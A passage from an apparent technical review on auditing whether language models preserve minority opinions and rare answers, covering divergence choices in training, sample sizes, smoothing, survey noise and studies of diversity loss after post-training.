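Williams and colleagues propose a framework designed to detect this kind of failure. They compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, represent ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was persona prompting, which tells the model whom to imitate. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that its developers had trained, each on Reddit posts from one group.

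They first scored each question separately, and OpinionGPT was closer to the survey for all but two of the groups. Then they looked at pairs of questions. For each pair, they measured whether groups with a high average answer on one question also had a high average on the other. They compared the resulting correlations with the real ones:

| | Match in pattern (higher is better) | Size of error (lower is better) |
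|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Shuffled survey answers | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the real survey | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompting better reproduced the pattern of which questions go together, while OpinionGPT had smaller errors. When the questions were combined into 12 topics, persona prompting was better on both measures, and OpinionGPT's match to the real pattern fell to about zero. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether an auditor scores questions one at a time or together, but neither method came close to the real pattern.

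The variety of answers offers no simple explanation for the result. Persona prompting often gave a single stereotyped answer, and OpinionGPT often showed more disagreement within a group than the survey did. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained versions may have drifted apart, while persona prompting uses one model for every group, which keeps the relations between groups more consistent.

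Their test measures links between the average answers of ten groups, not between the answers of individual people. They sampled every answer independently, so the simulated data contain no individuals whose answers could be linked. To test for links within individuals, an auditor would have to ask the model many questions in one conversation, repeat the conversation many times, and compare the combinations of answers with those of real respondents. This would distinguish a model that randomly picks a group to answer as once per conversation from one that picks again for every question. The two models get identical scores when each question is scored separately.

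## Testing whether small groups and rare answers survived

Choosing a score doesn't finish the auditor's work. A small group can drop out of the results because of the questions, the sampling settings or the number of samples, whichever distance the auditor uses. A careful audit has five steps:

1. Before seeing any output, write down the questions, the groups, the smallest group worth reporting, and how common a human answer must be before the model ought to give it.
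2. Sample the model with the temperature, system prompt and reasoning mode that users get.
3. Put the same questions to the model before and after training, and at any stage in between.
4. Report each group separately, with its sample size.
5. List every answer that people give and the model never does.

Choosing the questions before collecting data stops an auditor from building a case on an unusual example. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most replies compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, chose time and eleven other topics before collecting data. Within individual models, replies varied less for time than for any other topic.

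Settings can hide or create variety. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score responses with and without writing an explanation first. On one benchmark, the explanation cut the standard deviation of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who switches reasoning off to save money may find a spread of answers that users never see.

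The auditor also needs a rule for replies that don't give exactly one answer. Williams and colleagues mark replies that match no survey option as invalid, like a non-response in a human survey. Replies that list several answers are harder to handle. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 of 750 replies listed several metaphors instead of giving one. With these lists included, the replies were as varied as a set of about six equally common metaphors. Excluding the lists reduced that number to about two. Whether the auditor finds that a minority view has survived may depend on whether they count an answer listed fourth.

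### Tracing a lost answer through the pipeline

Groups A and B can now go through a whole pipeline. The developer merges them with the linear pool, weighted 70/30, so "high" gets 25.4% of the target. The reward model reproduces the pooled shares exactly as its choice probabilities. The developer then trains the policy from an even reference with reverse KL at β = 0.1, which raises each share to the tenth power:

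high / low = (0.254 / 0.645)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00009

The finished model outputs "high" 0.009% of the time, or about once in 11,000 answers. The linear pool was proportional, but training undid that proportionality. In welfare terms, the developer chose the Nash product when pooling and something close to the utilitarian sum when training.

Testing only the finished model would show that "high" is missing, but not why. The next table tracks the share of "high" through this pipeline and two others with similar results. In the third pipeline, the reference policy outputs "high" 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two answers.

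| Pipeline | Pooled target | Reward model | Reference policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, β = 0.1 | 25.4% | 25.4% | 33.3% | 0.009% |
| Total variation pool, β = 1 | 2% | 2% | 33.3% | 2% |
| Linear pool, β = 1, narrow reference | 25.4% | 25.4% | 1% | 0.7% |

In the first pipeline, the target, the reward model and the reference policy all still contain "high", so the final training step must have removed it. In the second, pooling removed it, and the training step reproduced a target that leaves out B. In the third, the reference policy already gave the answer almost no probability, and no value of β would raise its share above 1%.

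Rerunning the faulty step with one setting changed narrows the cause further. In the first pipeline, raising β to 1 brings "high" back to 25.4%, while switching to forward KL with β still at 0.1 brings it back only to 3.4%. The penalty's strength therefore contributed more to the loss than its direction. These tests require access to the reward model and the reference policy, which outside auditors of commercial models usually don't have.

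Separate results for each group matter just as much here. Training reduced the model's total variation distance to group A from 0.57 to 0.10 but increased its distance to group B from 0.47 to 0.95. The population-weighted average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.36, so an auditor who reported only the average would record an improvement.

The developer's own training logs can mislead in the same way. When the reference gives three answers equal probability, reverse KL cannot exceed ln 3, or 1.10, and the first pipeline has nearly reached that limit. Reverse KL would hardly change if "high" became a thousand times rarer. Forward KL from the reference is 8.2 and would keep rising, so there is good reason to log both directions, as Huang and colleagues do.

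### How many samples a rare answer needs

If the model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the answer at least once with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True share of the model's answers | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.009% | about 33,000 |

Seeing an answer once isn't the same as measuring it. Estimating a 1% share to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 samples.

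Large losses take far fewer samples to detect. If the model said "high" 25.4% of the time, eleven samples in a row without it would happen only 4% of the time. When an answer never appears in n samples, its true share is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so 500 samples without "high" would put its share below about 0.6%. The auditor can report that limit instead of claiming that the answer has vanished.

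With many questions, some rare answers will be missing from a model's samples by chance. If a model matches the public perfectly on 193 questions, each with one answer that 1% of people give, 500 samples per question will probably miss one or two of those answers (1.3 on average). Drawing fresh samples for the questions with missing answers helps distinguish these chance omissions from answers the model has actually lost.

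### Zero counts and smoothing

A count of zero also makes forward KL infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every probability, but the size of the constant can change which model scores better. Model X from the previous section, with shares of (0.75, 0.25, 0), never says "high". Compare it with a model that says "high" 90% of the time and each of the other answers 5% of the time. If the auditor adds 0.001 to every share, X has the lower forward KL, at 1.20 against 1.40. If the auditor adds one in a million instead, X has the higher forward KL, at 2.92 against 1.42.

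Reverse KL has the same problem when the target contains zeros, so *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match target distributions, smooths the target in its reverse KL experiments. An auditor who wants a single number can avoid the problem by using a bounded measure such as total variation and listing the missing answers separately. An auditor who prefers KL should publish the smoothing constant and show whether a smaller one changes the ranking.

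### Noise in the human data

Survey groups are samples too, and small samples are noisy. Suppose the survey reached 1,000 members of A but only 50 of B, and the auditor draws 500 answers from a model that can imitate either group perfectly. By chance alone, the total variation between the model's answers and the survey will be about 0.016 for A and 0.058 for B, so the model would appear to represent B almost four times worse than A. The problem is worst for rare answers, because a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing a view held by 1% of the group.

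*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes each group by one attribute at a time, such as age or religion, because combining attributes leaves too few respondents. It therefore can't show how a model represents, for instance, older religious women.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, correct for chance with a permutation test. Their benchmark asks models to draw random values from known distributions, such as the number of failed parts in an inspection. For each problem, the correction works as follows:

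1. Calculate W1 between the model's answers and a sample from the true distribution.
2. Mix the two samples together, split the mixture at random into two sets, and calculate W1 between those. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Subtract the average of the shuffled distances from the real one, and divide by their standard deviation.

A result near zero means the model's answers are no further from the truth than a random split would be. The same procedure works for survey data and other distances. For example, if the measured total variation from B were 0.10, subtracting the 0.058 expected by chance would leave about 0.04.

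The last step, dividing by the standard deviation, needs care when groups differ in size, because the result measures how certain the gap is rather than how large it is. The same real gap gives a much bigger result for 1,000 respondents than for 50, so a neglected small group can look fine because there is too little data to show the gap. Reporting the corrected distance before the division, with a margin of error, avoids this. Survey weights also complicate the test, because ordinary shuffling counts every respondent equally.

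Abaskohi and colleagues' main score can easily make a model look better than it is when there are few answers per problem. The score is the share of problems on which a statistical test detects no difference between the model's answers and the true distribution. Every model scores 100% with one answer per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 98% with two answers and 5% with a hundred.

### What tests of current models find

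Jiang and colleagues ran the largest test of open-ended answers, with 100 real user queries and more than 70 models. They measured how similar two replies were by comparing their embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

Replies to unrelated queries have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two replies to the same query share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of replies to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. By comparison, 61% of all same-query pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.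 Some narrowing remains after this correction, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests. In their revised text, Jiang and colleagues call that comparison a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Rare answers haven't disappeared either. When a language model labelled the original replies about time by their metaphor, 90% used the river, but the replies contained 144 different metaphors. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human baseline from crowdworkers but abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

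Hu and colleagues do have human data, from 20 datasets of surveys and behavioural experiments. Their score is based on total variation, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than an even spread across the answers. The best of 45 models available in 2025 scored 40.8. They compared 13 base models, which have learned only to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agree and lowered them where people are most divided. The correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94.

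Tuning stops helping at about 0.8 on their 0-to-1 scale of disagreement. The poll on AI scores 0.76, which is near that point.

Part of this pattern may come from the method, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' option probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. A base model that spreads its probability across the options because it lacks the relevant information will also score well on a question that divides people evenly.

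The five best models' scores fell further when the task was to answer as a particular group. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for gender. These are probably upper limits, because Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differ most.

UnpredictaBench avoids uncertainty about the human data, since the correct distribution is known. Its results also suggest that tuning reduces the ability to match a distribution. With 100 answers per problem, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 11.3% as a base model to 2.8% after tuning, Qwen3.5-2B from 16.6% to 13.3%, and Ministral-3B from 17.8% to 16.6%. (The paper's discussion describes these changes as small improvements, but its detailed scores show declines.)

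The best evidence on where variety disappears comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released every stage of training. On 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

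| Version | Training on example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think version lost 78%. Some of the loss elsewhere was an improvement, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

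None of this shows which opinions went missing, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. The Think version's answers on PRISM still often contradicted one another, which could mean that it expresses several views or that it is incoherent. Also, an answer that a model gives 1% of the time will be absent from a set of sixteen samples 85% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the loss a developer can reverse without retraining. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the Think model's reasoning, found no recovery, and concluded that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. But Schaeffer and colleagues found more variety when they reworded the request. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of classifiable replies, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A model can therefore still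 be able to give an answer that almost no one sees unless they know how to ask for it.

### Whether the divergence is responsible

Training narrows a model's answers, but this doesn't show that reverse KL is the cause. The Olmo models lost the most variety when they were trained on example answers, a stage that minimizes the log loss, which is a forward KL. The Think version lost 62% of its variety at this stage, even though forward KL is the "mode covering" direction. Its examples came from only two other models, so a model that covered them would still give a narrow range of answers. When the developers retrained this version on broader data to make Instruct, it typically recovered 40% of the lost variety.

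The later stages don't isolate the effect of reverse KL either. DPO, which has a reverse KL penalty, removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty and had little effect. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all their variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

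Karouzos and colleagues suggest that keeping more variety may require forward KL or no KL penalty, but they didn't test either change on its own. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives evidence against removing the penalty. In its analysis of planning tasks, variety keeps falling without a KL penalty, while adding one preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. The penalty helps most when the base model is already capable.

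Hu and colleagues attribute their result to reverse KL, but their evidence doesn't isolate that cause. Their statistical analysis split the effect of tuning into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points associated with less varied output. The analysis doesn't identify what made the output less varied, and tuned models differ from base models in their data and rewards as well as in any KL penalty.

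Experiments that change only the divergence are more informative. *DyJR* (2026) trains a model on reasoning problems while penalizing its divergence from its recent successful answers. Average accuracy was 34.1 with Jensen-Shannon, 32.5 with forward KL and 29.4 with reverse KL, compared with 29.8 for ordinary GRPO. But keeping Jensen-Shannon and replacing the recent answers with a fixed reference lowered accuracy to 31.7, a bigger drop than switching to forward KL caused. These scores measure accuracy on problems with correct answers, so they provide little evidence about variety and, like the mathematics results from Li and colleagues, none about minority opinions.

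A direct test would start several training runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data and rewards, and vary only the divergence. It would tune β so that every run reached the same average reward, then audit the resulting models on questions where people's support for each answer is known. None of these studies ran such a test on contested opinions. The test need not take many samples. If the difference were as large as in the pipeline example, 300 answers per question would contain about ten "high" answers under forward KL and probably none under reverse KL.
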